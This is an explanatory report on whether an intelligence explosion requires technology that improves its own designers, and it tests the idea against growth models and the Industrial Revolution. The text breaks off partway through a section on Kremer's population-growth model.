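# Does an intelligence explosion require technology that improves its designers? The Industrial Revolution and six other cases

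## The argument and the distinction it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of minds or machines that happens because they improve the means of designing their successors. The name comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Most discussion of it today concerns artificial intelligence (AI). A system good enough at AI research would help to build a better system, which would in turn be better at AI research. The same reasoning would apply to people who found a way to improve their own brains.

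The argument is general enough that past technologies are a natural comparison. Steam power and factory machinery multiplied what a worker could produce, and economic growth sped up. On the usual account, this was not an intelligence explosion, because the people who designed machines in 1850 had the same brains as those who designed them in 1750. On this view, the steam engine was an amplifying technology, one that raises what people can produce without raising designing capacity. Designing capacity is the total ability applied to the next technology: how many designers there are, how fast they work and how capable each one is. This report tests the distinction between raising production and raising designing capacity on seven cases, from the steam engine to AI systems that do AI research.

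### Good's argument

Good had the core of the idea by 1959. Once a machine is good enough, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote, people can set it to designing a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will "clearly occur". The passage that later authors quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

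1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself.
4. Each better machine could do the same again.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

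Good left the fourth step implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The conclusion depends on it, because one machine designing one better machine is only a single improvement. Good also added a proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but this affects whether the explosion goes well, not whether it happens.

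The paper also answers an objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but replied that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Much depends on this assumption that extra intelligence is cheap once engineers can build ordinary intelligence. Good called it "fairly probable" but gave no evidence for it.

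In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identifies the argument's key assumption, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and sees several ways it could fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence. Returns may diminish, so that each improvement takes more effort than the last. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yielded 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, even over infinitely many generations. Or a more intelligent system may be no better at designing intelligent systems.

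That last possibility led Chalmers to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only some capacity that rises together with the ability to create systems that have more of it. One of his examples is programming skill, since a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. Other abilities, such as particular kinds of reasoning, also rise if they are correlated with that capacity. The argument therefore requires the ability to design to grow, but how much else grows with it is a separate question.

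### "Closes the loop"

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put Good's claim about machines in terms of technology as a whole. He wrote that intelligence has always been the source of technology, and that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, this "closes the loop" and creates a positive feedback cycle.

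In a feedback loop, the output of a process later becomes an input to the same process. Yudkowsky's example is a brain–computer interface. Suppose that engineers build one that makes its users substantially more intelligent. Those users will probably design the next interface, and do it better because they are smarter. The users of that second model then design a third. In a short talk from the same period, Yudkowsky contrasted this with giving soldiers super-strong bionic arms. He observed that humanity did not come to dominate the Earth by lifting heavier weights than other species, so stronger arms would not improve the source of its power. In the same talk, he compared the feedback loop to a pen balanced on end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts even a little.

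Yudkowsky's main aim in 2007 was to stop people from confusing this claim with two others that also go under the name "singularity". One he called accelerating change, and linked to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up; in its strong form the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so that forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision. The other he called the event horizon, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Here technology soon improves on human intelligence, and in the strong form nobody can predict anything about what follows, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart. (To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level.)

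Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's view that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion, according to which progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

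Kurzweil's core claim matters most for the comparison with history. It also describes a loop, but this one can run through tools, wealth and accumulated knowledge without making anyone more intelligent. If that were enough for an intelligence explosion, the Industrial Revolution would be an excellent example. Yudkowsky's loop has to make the designer more intelligent. He made this distinction again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he warned that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic speed-up. As he read it, the thesis would not cover even an economy that doubled every few months by running software copies of human workers, so long as nobody in it was smarter than an existing human or able to invent someone smarter.

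### How strict is the requirement?

Other authors draw the distinction differently. Suppose a firm has a hundred engineers who design computers.

Suppose the firm's new computer makes each engineer better at engineering, able to find designs that none of them could have found before. Then the designers themselves have become smarter, and the loop closes in the strictest sense. This is Yudkowsky's requirement, and critics tend to state it the same way. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the intelligence explosion hypothesis, describes it as beginning with artificial agents that gain the ability to improve their own intelligence.

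Now suppose that the engineers stay as clever as they were, but the computer halves the time they need for a design, or runs programs that do the work of another hundred engineers. Either change doubles design capacity. This satisfies a broader reading of the requirement, under which an increase in the number, speed or quality of designers is enough.

Or suppose that the computer merely sells well, and the firm puts the profit into a larger factory, which makes more computers and more profit. Output feeds back into growth here as well, yet the design office looks the same as before. On the loosest reading this also counts. (If the firm spends the profit on hiring engineers, designing capacity does grow, which shows how little the nature of the product may settle by itself.)

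Recursive self-improvement usually means that a system helps improve itself or its successor, which then contributes more to the next improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that some people use the phrase more loosely, for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. In that sense it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, so the loose definition cannot explain why some loops run away and others do not.

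The strictest reading may instead exclude too much. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AI running on those computers does the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. The designers never become smarter than the ones who began the process. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent because in principle either could explode without the other. He also mentions a population explosion of AI researchers, an idea he credits to Solomonoff.

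Physical limits would cut the series short, but it shows that, in principle, a loop can accelerate through speed alone. Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. Ord says that a model in which AI labour multiplies is not really a model of an intelligence explosion at all, and calls it an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" instead. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, use "intelligence explosion" for the transition from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is narrower than almost anyone else's usage. The rest of the disagreement is about mechanism, which raises three questions in each case: what did the technology improve, did that improvement feed back into design work, and was the feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate?

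A better loom improves cloth but doesn't help engineers design the next loom. A drawing program that saves engineers a tenth of their time does help them design new technology, but progress may still slow down. Whether it does depends partly on how much the technology improves design, and working that out takes some arithmetic.

### When a loop accelerates

A hypothetical technology starts at level 100 on some suitable scale and improves once a year under one of three rules. It gains 10, 10 per cent of its current level, or the square of its current level divided by 1,000. The first year's gain is 10 under each rule.

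| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 5% |
| 10 per cent of A | 110 | 161 | 259 | 10% |
| A²/1,000 | 110 | 180 | about 613 | 43% |

There is no feedback under the fixed gain. Under the percentage rule, a higher level produces a larger gain, which is a feedback loop, but the growth rate stays constant. The growth rate rises only under the squared rule.

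A single equation covers all three: dA/dt = kA^p. Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent. The table's rows have p equal to 0, 1 and 2. Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1, exponential when p is 1, and faster than exponential when p is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration when p stays above 1 without added outside input, such as more human researchers.

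The table moves in yearly steps, and its results depend heavily on the length of the step. Under the squared rule, taking two half-sized steps a year instead of one would bring the level after ten years to about 955. If improvement were continuous, the level would go to infinity at ten years. Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, and he proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a fixed lower limit, growth can still be faster than every exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date. He thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because some loops, such as designing a successor to today's chip-making equipment, take decades.

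The first controlled nuclear chain reaction shows the effect of generation time, and Yudkowsky uses it to introduce the problem, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, a figure physicists call k (unrelated to the constant above). Because a small share of the neutrons came out late, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, which gave Fermi ample time to shut it down. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had given the same 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

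Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by the equivalent of k, which is how much further improvement each improvement sets off. He calls the result an intelligence fizzle if this number is well below 1, an intelligence combustion if it is slightly above 1, and an intelligence explosion if it is far above 1 and generation times are short. In a combustion, the economy moves gradually to a higher rate of growth. But k and p measure different things. The reaction in a pile with a steady k above 1 grows exponentially, so its p is exactly 1, however fast it grows.

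### Jones's equation

What decides whether p is above or below 1? Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt the rate at which it improves.
- L is the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or struggle to coordinate. With λ at 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only about 41 per cent more progress.
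- β (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have picked off the easy ones. A larger β means that returns diminish faster.

Suppose first that the number of researchers is fixed. Then A is the only variable on the right-hand side that changes, and the growth exponent p is 1−β. Since p is below 1 for any positive β, progress slows in percentage terms however much the product improves.

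Now let the technology supply its own researchers. Let A stand for how efficiently AI software turns computing power into research work, and C for the amount of computing power. The number of researchers, human or equivalent, is then L = CA. With C held fixed, putting CA in the place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so the growth exponent has risen by λ, to p = 1+λ−β. It passes 1 exactly when λ is larger than β: the extra researchers must add more than the growing difficulty of the work takes away.

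The same condition often appears as a ratio. Imagine that the research workforce has been growing at a steady rate for a long time, so that the total of all research done so far doubles as often as the workforce does. In Jones's equation, technology can then grow steadily only if its own growth rate is λ/β times that of the workforce. So each doubling of cumulative research brings λ/β doublings of technology. This number is the returns to research effort, r, and r above 1 means the same as λ above β, and hence p above 1. (Ord writes r for the exponent p, which invites confusion with the papers that estimate r for AI.)

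Two invented examples, both with λ = 0.5, show how much growth depends on β. The table compares the growth rate after ten doublings of A, roughly a thousandfold improvement, with the rate at the start.

| | p with researchers fixed | Growth rate after ten doublings | p when technology supplies the researchers | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 (r = 1.25) | 0.6 | one sixteenth | 1.1 | twice as high |
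| β = 0.8 (r = 0.625) | 0.2 | 1/256 | 0.7 | one eighth |

With β at 0.4, closing the loop turns a slowdown into a fairly mild acceleration. With β at 0.8, closing it makes a 32-fold difference (1/8 rather than 1/256), but progress still dwindles. Both technologies improve their designers' capacity, so both would meet a requirement for only a loop through the design office, but only the one with β at 0.4 accelerates.

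The model omits some of what Good had in mind, because its researchers become more numerous but never smarter. Ord therefore regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that raised their intelligence. Other factors work against acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues stress bottlenecks, which are inputs that researchers cannot quickly increase or replace, such as human judgement, data or computing power for experiments. A bottleneck limits the whole process however much the rest of it improves. It lowers p as the loop repeats, so an acceleration can begin and then stop.

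### How "unquestionably" fares

Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's "unquestionably" and reject it. They argue that diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent the explosion even if the machine does design better machines. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reached a similar conclusion using the example of computer chess. From the 1980s onwards, computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, but chess strength rose in a nearly straight line. The post measured strength by Elo ratings, a scale on which a player with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time. If designing machines is like playing chess, and the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, then a self-improving machine's growth would be barely faster than linear. The author finds it very plausible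 that machine design works this way, but concedes that nobody knows.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. Measured by those odds, the same machines improved exponentially. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that for almost any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, it fails on some rescaled version. One advantage of using efficiency rather than intelligence in Jones's equation is that doubling efficiency has a definite meaning, since the same computers then do twice as much research.

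The chess curve does not refute Good's prediction of an explosion, but Jones's equation is enough to show that he was not entitled to the word "unquestionably". Whether closing the loop produces an explosion depends on how λ compares with β in the technology at hand, which has to be measured. Economists have measured part of this for older technologies. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, which cover industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology raises the rate of further improvement by well under 1 per cent when the number of researchers stays the same. Steady progress in those industries took an ever-growing research effort, so they needed a continuing supply of additional researchers.

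## The Industrial Revolution

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1850. In that time Britain went from making things by hand, using muscle, wind and water power, to making many of them in factories with machines and coal. The Industrial Revolution is the standard example of an amplifying technology, but designing capacity may not have stayed the same. Britain had many more people working on inventions in 1850 than in 1750, and they had better tools and books.

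### Thread, power and iron

The best-known inventions came in cotton spinning. A spinner at a hand wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time, on a single spindle. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, had 16 spindles. According to *Cotton and the Industrial Revolution*, a University of Warwick teaching handout, a wheel produced about 8 hanks of cotton a day and a jenny about 25, or roughly three times as much yarn from 16 times as many spindles. Richard Arkwright's water-frame followed later in the 1760s, and Samuel Crompton's mule in about 1779.

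Most of the gain from spinning machinery came after the original inventions, as the machines grew bigger and faster and needed fewer workers. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements that offered more than 20,000 spinning machines for sale between 1780 and 1835. They conclude that historians have overstated the jump from hand to machine spinning. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the original breakthroughs macro-inventions and the later improvements micro-inventions. Estimates from the time put the number of machine spindles at about 2.4 million in 1789, 4.7 million in 1811 and 17.5 million in 1845. These figures are rough; Crompton, for example, made the 1811 count to support his own claim for compensation from Parliament.

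Steam power improved for longer. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then condensed it with cold water, so that atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. Heating and cooling the cylinder on every stroke wasted most of the fuel. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate chamber and kept the cylinder hot. Early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work that one horsepower does in an hour), according to Jason Crawford's essay *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) recounts that the engineer John Smeaton cut this to 17.6 pounds in his best Newcomen engine and found that Watt's burned exactly half as much. The best engines of the late 1800s needed less than one pound.

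That is about five and a half doublings of fuel efficiency in roughly 170 years. A pound of good coal holds only about five times the energy of one horsepower-hour, so even a perfect engine could have been at most about five times as efficient as the late Victorian ones.

The main change in ironmaking was the switch from charcoal to coal as the fuel for smelting and refining. British ironmasters produced around 68,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and more than 2 million tons a year by 1850.

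### How fast Britain grew

Better data have led economic historians to revise their earlier view that these inventions made the British economy take off around 1800. The growth rates below, in per cent a year, come from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019). Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for, and economists use it as a rough gauge of technology.

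| Period | Output | Output per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| 1924–1937 | 2.13 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1950–1973 | 3.36 | 3.74 | 2.44 |
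| 1973–1995 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 1.27 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.88 | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| 2007–2016 | 0.95 | 0.07 | −0.29 |

At these rates, output per hour rose by only about a fifth in the seventy years from 1760 to 1830, then by nearly nine-tenths in the next forty-three. The early figures are uncertain, and Crafts warns that estimates of hours worked are not very reliable. His explanation for the slow start is that the new machines affected only a small part of the economy. Between 1760 and 1830, steam added less than 0.02 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

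*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses a different method, based on English wages and population, and finds a similar result but an earlier beginning. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, wages fall as population grows. Plague halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose; the population then recovered, and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost the same as in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, wages were higher than the population would predict. The paper estimates that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860, so growth began more than a century before Watt. It also attributes much of the later increase in output to the falling importance of land, as coal replaced fuels and animals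 that needed fields and forests.

Growth also did not keep accelerating. British growth in output per hour halved after 1873. It reached a second, higher peak after the Second World War, when European economies were catching up with American methods, and has since fallen back. The Economics Observatory notes that the United States grew faster than Britain after 1870. US output per person has grown at close to 2 per cent a year for about a century and a half, a regularity that Charles Jones has emphasised. Growth in the leading economies thus rose from almost nothing to a few per cent a year and then settled.

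The Industrial Revolution was unlike a runaway loop, as the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p helps to show. Between 1700–1760 and 1856–1873, the growth rate of total factor productivity (A) rose about ninefold, while its level rose by only about half. If higher productivity alone had caused that acceleration, p would have to be about 6.5, and productivity would have gone to infinity in the late 1870s. Instead, its growth rate fell by half. Something other than the level of technology must have produced most of the acceleration, most likely the spread of machinery from a few industries to many and an increase in the number of people trying to improve it.

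### The unchanged brain

The usual reason for excluding the Industrial Revolution comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book on global catastrophes. He grants that people improve themselves to some extent, since learning and practice can make them better at learning. Discoveries also help people make further discoveries, so in a sense "knowledge feeds on itself". But he regards the human brain as the ultimate source of discovery, and nobody has rewritten the brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. He also contrasts AI with other impressive technologies, noting that tall enough skyscrapers "don't potentially start doing their own engineering".

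On this view, industry is a delayed result of a much earlier change in the brain. In the 2007 talk, Yudkowsky called everything from agriculture to nuclear weapons a side effect of the last great jump in intelligence, the rise of humans tens of thousands of years ago. Muehlhauser tells the same history at more length in an online book. In his account, very little happens for billions of years, until replicating molecules appear, followed by brains and a species of ape that shares 99 per cent of its coding DNA with chimpanzees. These apes are clever enough to domesticate crops. Farming leads to settled life and trade, and trade leads to writing, which people need to keep track of debts. Food surpluses let some people specialise in other problems, and these specialists produce science, technology and the Industrial Revolution. Since humans still can't rewrite their own cognitive algorithms,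 Muehlhauser concludes that the future contains "a feedback loop that the past does not".

The premise that the brain has been much the same for ten thousand years is hard to dispute, but it means the brain cannot explain why English productivity growth was zero in 1500 and positive in 1700. Something else about the way people designed things must have changed. Muehlhauser's own history contains a good candidate. Crops free people from farming, and some of those people invent better tools, including better ways of growing crops. This feedback loop through designing capacity is thousands of years old. The past lacked only the stricter loop, in which the designers become more intelligent.

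Yudkowsky could accept all this and still argue that if more people, better tools and accumulated knowledge did so much while the brain stayed fixed, a technology that also improved the brain might do much more. This depends on whether the brain is the bottleneck. It may be, but if progress in 1850 was held up by a lack of capital or accurate machinery, or by slow experiments, cleverer engineers would have faced the same delays.

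### Loops through coal, tools and knowledge

Steam engines drained the coal mines that fuelled them. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it rarely paid to run one anywhere except at a coal mine, where fuel was almost free. Draining the mines let miners dig below the water table and produce more coal for more engines. The strength of this feedback loop is hard to measure. The price of coal at the pithead was fairly flat, which could mean either that seams stayed easy to mine and mining methods improved little, or that seams became harder to mine and steady improvements made up for it.

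The loop reached the designers indirectly, through money. Mine owners bought a very bad engine, and their custom gave engineers sixty years to study and improve it. Allen (2010) argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that many of the ideas behind the great inventions were banal, and that the hard part was the research and development needed to make them work. People did this work where they expected to profit from it. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour by burning fuel was worth developing in Britain when it would have lost money in France or China. Engineers also closely followed prices when they designed silk mills. The Lombe brothers' mill in Derby, built in 1715–19, ran on an expensive water wheel. When the Japanese built a mill with European-style machinery in about 1870, they replaced the water wheel with a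 man turning a crank.

If Allen is right, cheap coal increased designing capacity by making it profitable for more people to be inventors. In Jones's equation, this raises L, the number of researchers, without improving any researcher's ability.

Machine tools came closer to the design office. Watt's engine needed a piston that fitted its cylinder tightly, and he could not get one until John Wilkinson developed a machine for boring cylinders accurately in the mid-1770s. In about 1800 Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut precise screws. A precise screw is also the part that guides the cutting tool of such a lathe, so an accurate lathe could help to make a more accurate one. This resembles Good's machine that designs a better machine, except that the lathe did only the making. Maudslay still did the designing. (Industry that builds more of itself raises separate questions about growth.)

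Better tools did help designers, who could build trial versions faster and specify parts that no craftsman could have filed by hand. But faster building can speed up design only so much. Suppose half the work of developing an engine is building trial versions and the other half is deciding what to change. Tools that make building ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even instant building would only double the pace. Thinking becomes the bottleneck, which is another form of Yudkowsky's point about the brain.

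Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the origins of sustained growth, describes a loop in which thinking itself became more productive. He divides useful knowledge into knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to do things. Before the eighteenth century, craftsmen had many working techniques but little idea why they worked, so they had no guide to what to try next and improvement soon stopped. During the Enlightenment, learned societies, journals and encyclopaedias made it much easier to find out what other people knew. Inventors could draw on an understanding of heat, pressure or chemistry, and their machines gave scientists new things to explain. For example, Sadi Carnot's 1824 analysis of the steam engine became a foundation of thermodynamics, which later engineers used to design better engines. Mokyr credits the steady stream of micro-inventions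 with ensuring that industrial Britain's gains did not "fizzle out like similar bursts of macro-inventions in earlier times" (quoted by Maw and colleagues).

Allen and Mokyr disagree about why Britain industrialised first. Allen accepts that science supplied a couple of key ideas and that high levels of literacy and numeracy mattered, but points out that Britain had no lead over the Netherlands or Belgium in those respects. For the comparison with an intelligence explosion, though, their accounts are complementary, since Allen explains why more people were inventing and Mokyr explains why each of them made more progress.

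No one has a direct measure of how much designing capacity rose, but patents give a rough idea. Inventors took out about a hundred in England in the 1750s and more than four thousand in the 1840s, while the population nearly tripled. Patenting habits also changed, and many patents were worthless, so the true increase in inventive effort was probably smaller. It still looks much larger than the increase in the rate of progress, since total factor productivity grew only about three times as fast in 1830–1856 as in 1700–1760. Jones's equation predicts that when returns diminish, a large rise in effort will produce a modest rise in growth.

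Greater wealth can also feed back into design through education, for which there is better evidence. Crafts reports estimates of labour quality, which for the period before 1856 depend only on years of schooling. They barely change between 1760 and 1830, so industrialisation began without any noticeable improvement in the average worker's education. From 1873 to 1913, labour quality rose by 0.9 per cent a year, or over 40 per cent in all, partly because people moved into more skilled occupations. In that period, growth in output per hour fell by half. The figures cover the whole workforce and do not measure engineers separately. But if a richer country's investment in its own people were enough to cause runaway progress, a slowdown in late Victorian Britain would be surprising.

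### "The Singularity has happened"

Some writers think the exclusion is a mistake. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the Singularity has already happened, that it is usually called the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that this period had the features people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life changed profoundly, including people's mentality and their relation to the natural world. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced their fusion with machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which Shalizi identified as the market system and modern bureaucracy, tended relentlessly to expand.

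The economist DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, supported Shalizi with an argument about the pace of history. Before about 1800, DeLong wrote, economies changed little in a century, and a historian had to look across perhaps five hundred years to see a change. Since then, economic change has been fast enough to drive the rest of history. Most people who have ever lived spent their lives farming, herding, spinning, digging and building. In the richest societies, a small and shrinking share of people do this work, and most of them do it by controlling machines.

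Shalizi called his idea that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity a "semi-crank pet notion", but it deserves a serious answer. It poses a problem for two of the three schools of thought about the singularity that Yudkowsky distinguished. One defines a singularity as accelerating technological change, which the nineteenth century had. Another defines it as a horizon past which nobody can foresee what life will be like, and people in 1750 faced such a horizon.

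Good's argument for an intelligence explosion describes a mechanism, in which better designers make still better designers. Most of Shalizi's checklist describes consequences (how much changed, how fast and how strange it was), and a different mechanism could produce the same ones. The checklist also leaves out an implication of Good's mechanism, that progress should keep speeding up until it meets a limit. British productivity growth had passed its first peak by 1873.

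The item about markets and bureaucracies is harder to dismiss, because it does concern a mechanism. Inventors learned from prices which machines were worth developing, as in Allen's account, and large organisations coordinated the work of far more people than any individual could. If the designing intelligence is the whole civilisation rather than a single brain, it did become more capable in the nineteenth century. But this did not produce ever-faster growth, so this reading supports Shalizi on whether the feedback loop closed but not on whether it led to runaway growth.

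His end date is also hard to reconcile with the economic record. British output per hour grew more than three times as fast in 1950–1973 as in 1873–1913. DeLong himself divided the transformation into two stages, the second running from 1870 to 2010. The early part was so slow that *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) describes it as a gradual acceleration instead of a take-off.

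### The yardstick for transformative AI

Shalizi's emphasis on consequences is well suited to a different concept, transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately left open how this would happen. The AI doesn't have to match people in every respect or improve itself. A system that automated much of the world's ordinary work could qualify without contributing anything to the design of its successor.

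The Industrial Revolution is a useful benchmark because it is large, well documented and involves no assumption about superhuman minds. It also shows how late the evidence can arrive. Someone measuring steam's effect on productivity in 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, would have found almost none, although by Karnofsky's standard steam was already part of one of the most important transitions in history.

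Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from that delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, each of which has its own pace. They expect adoption to be slow because it depends on people changing how they work. One of their main examples is electric power, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The gains depended on a new kind of factory. Maw and colleagues describe this as a change from vertical to horizontal organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect work to change as it did in the Industrial Revolution, when people moved from manual labour to operating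 and supervising machines. They predict that more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI.

They distinguished trying AI from relying on it, citing an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, although about 40 per cent of American adults had used it by August 2024. Those numbers are now two years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

The history of cotton suggests that adoption can also be fast. By Maw and colleagues' estimates, the number of mule spindles in Britain rose from 50,000 in 1787 to 700,000 in 1789. Those figures may be badly off, but the mule still dominated the industry within about thirty years of its invention. Early jennies spread quickly too. Arkwright estimated in 1784 that two-thirds of them were in workers' homes, where a family could put one in a spare corner without reorganising anything. The adoption of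 electric motors, by contrast, had to wait for new factories. AI probably resembles both. An office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to hand over decisions to AI has to change its procedures, training and liability arrangements.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, made a related objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions, and that the pace of past technologies does not limit one that can do research. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025) clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Later that year, they and members of the AI Futures Project wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.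 They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until what they called strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it soon.

The disagreement is then about whether such systems are coming soon and what could hold them back. Slow adoption across the economy could do so only partly. Steam engine builders had to sell their engines to mines and mills before the profits could pay for better designs, so slow adoption meant slow improvement. A company that uses its own AI to do AI research still needs money, chips and experiments, some of which depend on the wider economy, but it can use the AI to work on the next design without waiting for other businesses to adopt it.

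## Population growth before the Industrial Revolution

Steam engines led to better steam engines mostly by making money, which paid more people to work on them. An older feedback loop, through food, added designers without making any of them smarter. A better plough or a new crop lets the same land feed more people, and more people have more ideas, including ideas for better ploughs and crops.

The feedback loop between population and technology works only if ideas spread and extra food leads to more people. Ideas can spread because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, a property economists call nonrivalry. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether ten farmers copy it or ten million do. A larger population produces more inventions, and each can benefit everybody. Thomas Malthus described the link from food to population in 1798. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested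 this link in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries before industrialisation. They found that better technology had led to larger populations but not significantly richer ones.

### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer combined the two links in a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Output depends on technology, the number of people and a fixed amount of land. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version, population adjusts immediately, so income per person stays constant and better technology only increases the population.

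If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, then output per person is proportional to A/N^(1/3), where A is the level of technology and N is population. If A doubles, N must grow eightfold before output per person returns to its original level, so N is proportional to A³.

For the research side, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. This is Jones's equation with the whole population counted as researchers (L = N), no duplicated work (λ = 1) and ideas that never get harder to find (β = 0). It reduces to dA/dt = δNA. Putting A³ in the place of N gives

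dA/dt = kA⁴

so the growth exponent p is 4. Population always grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Its growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which makes its own exponent 2.

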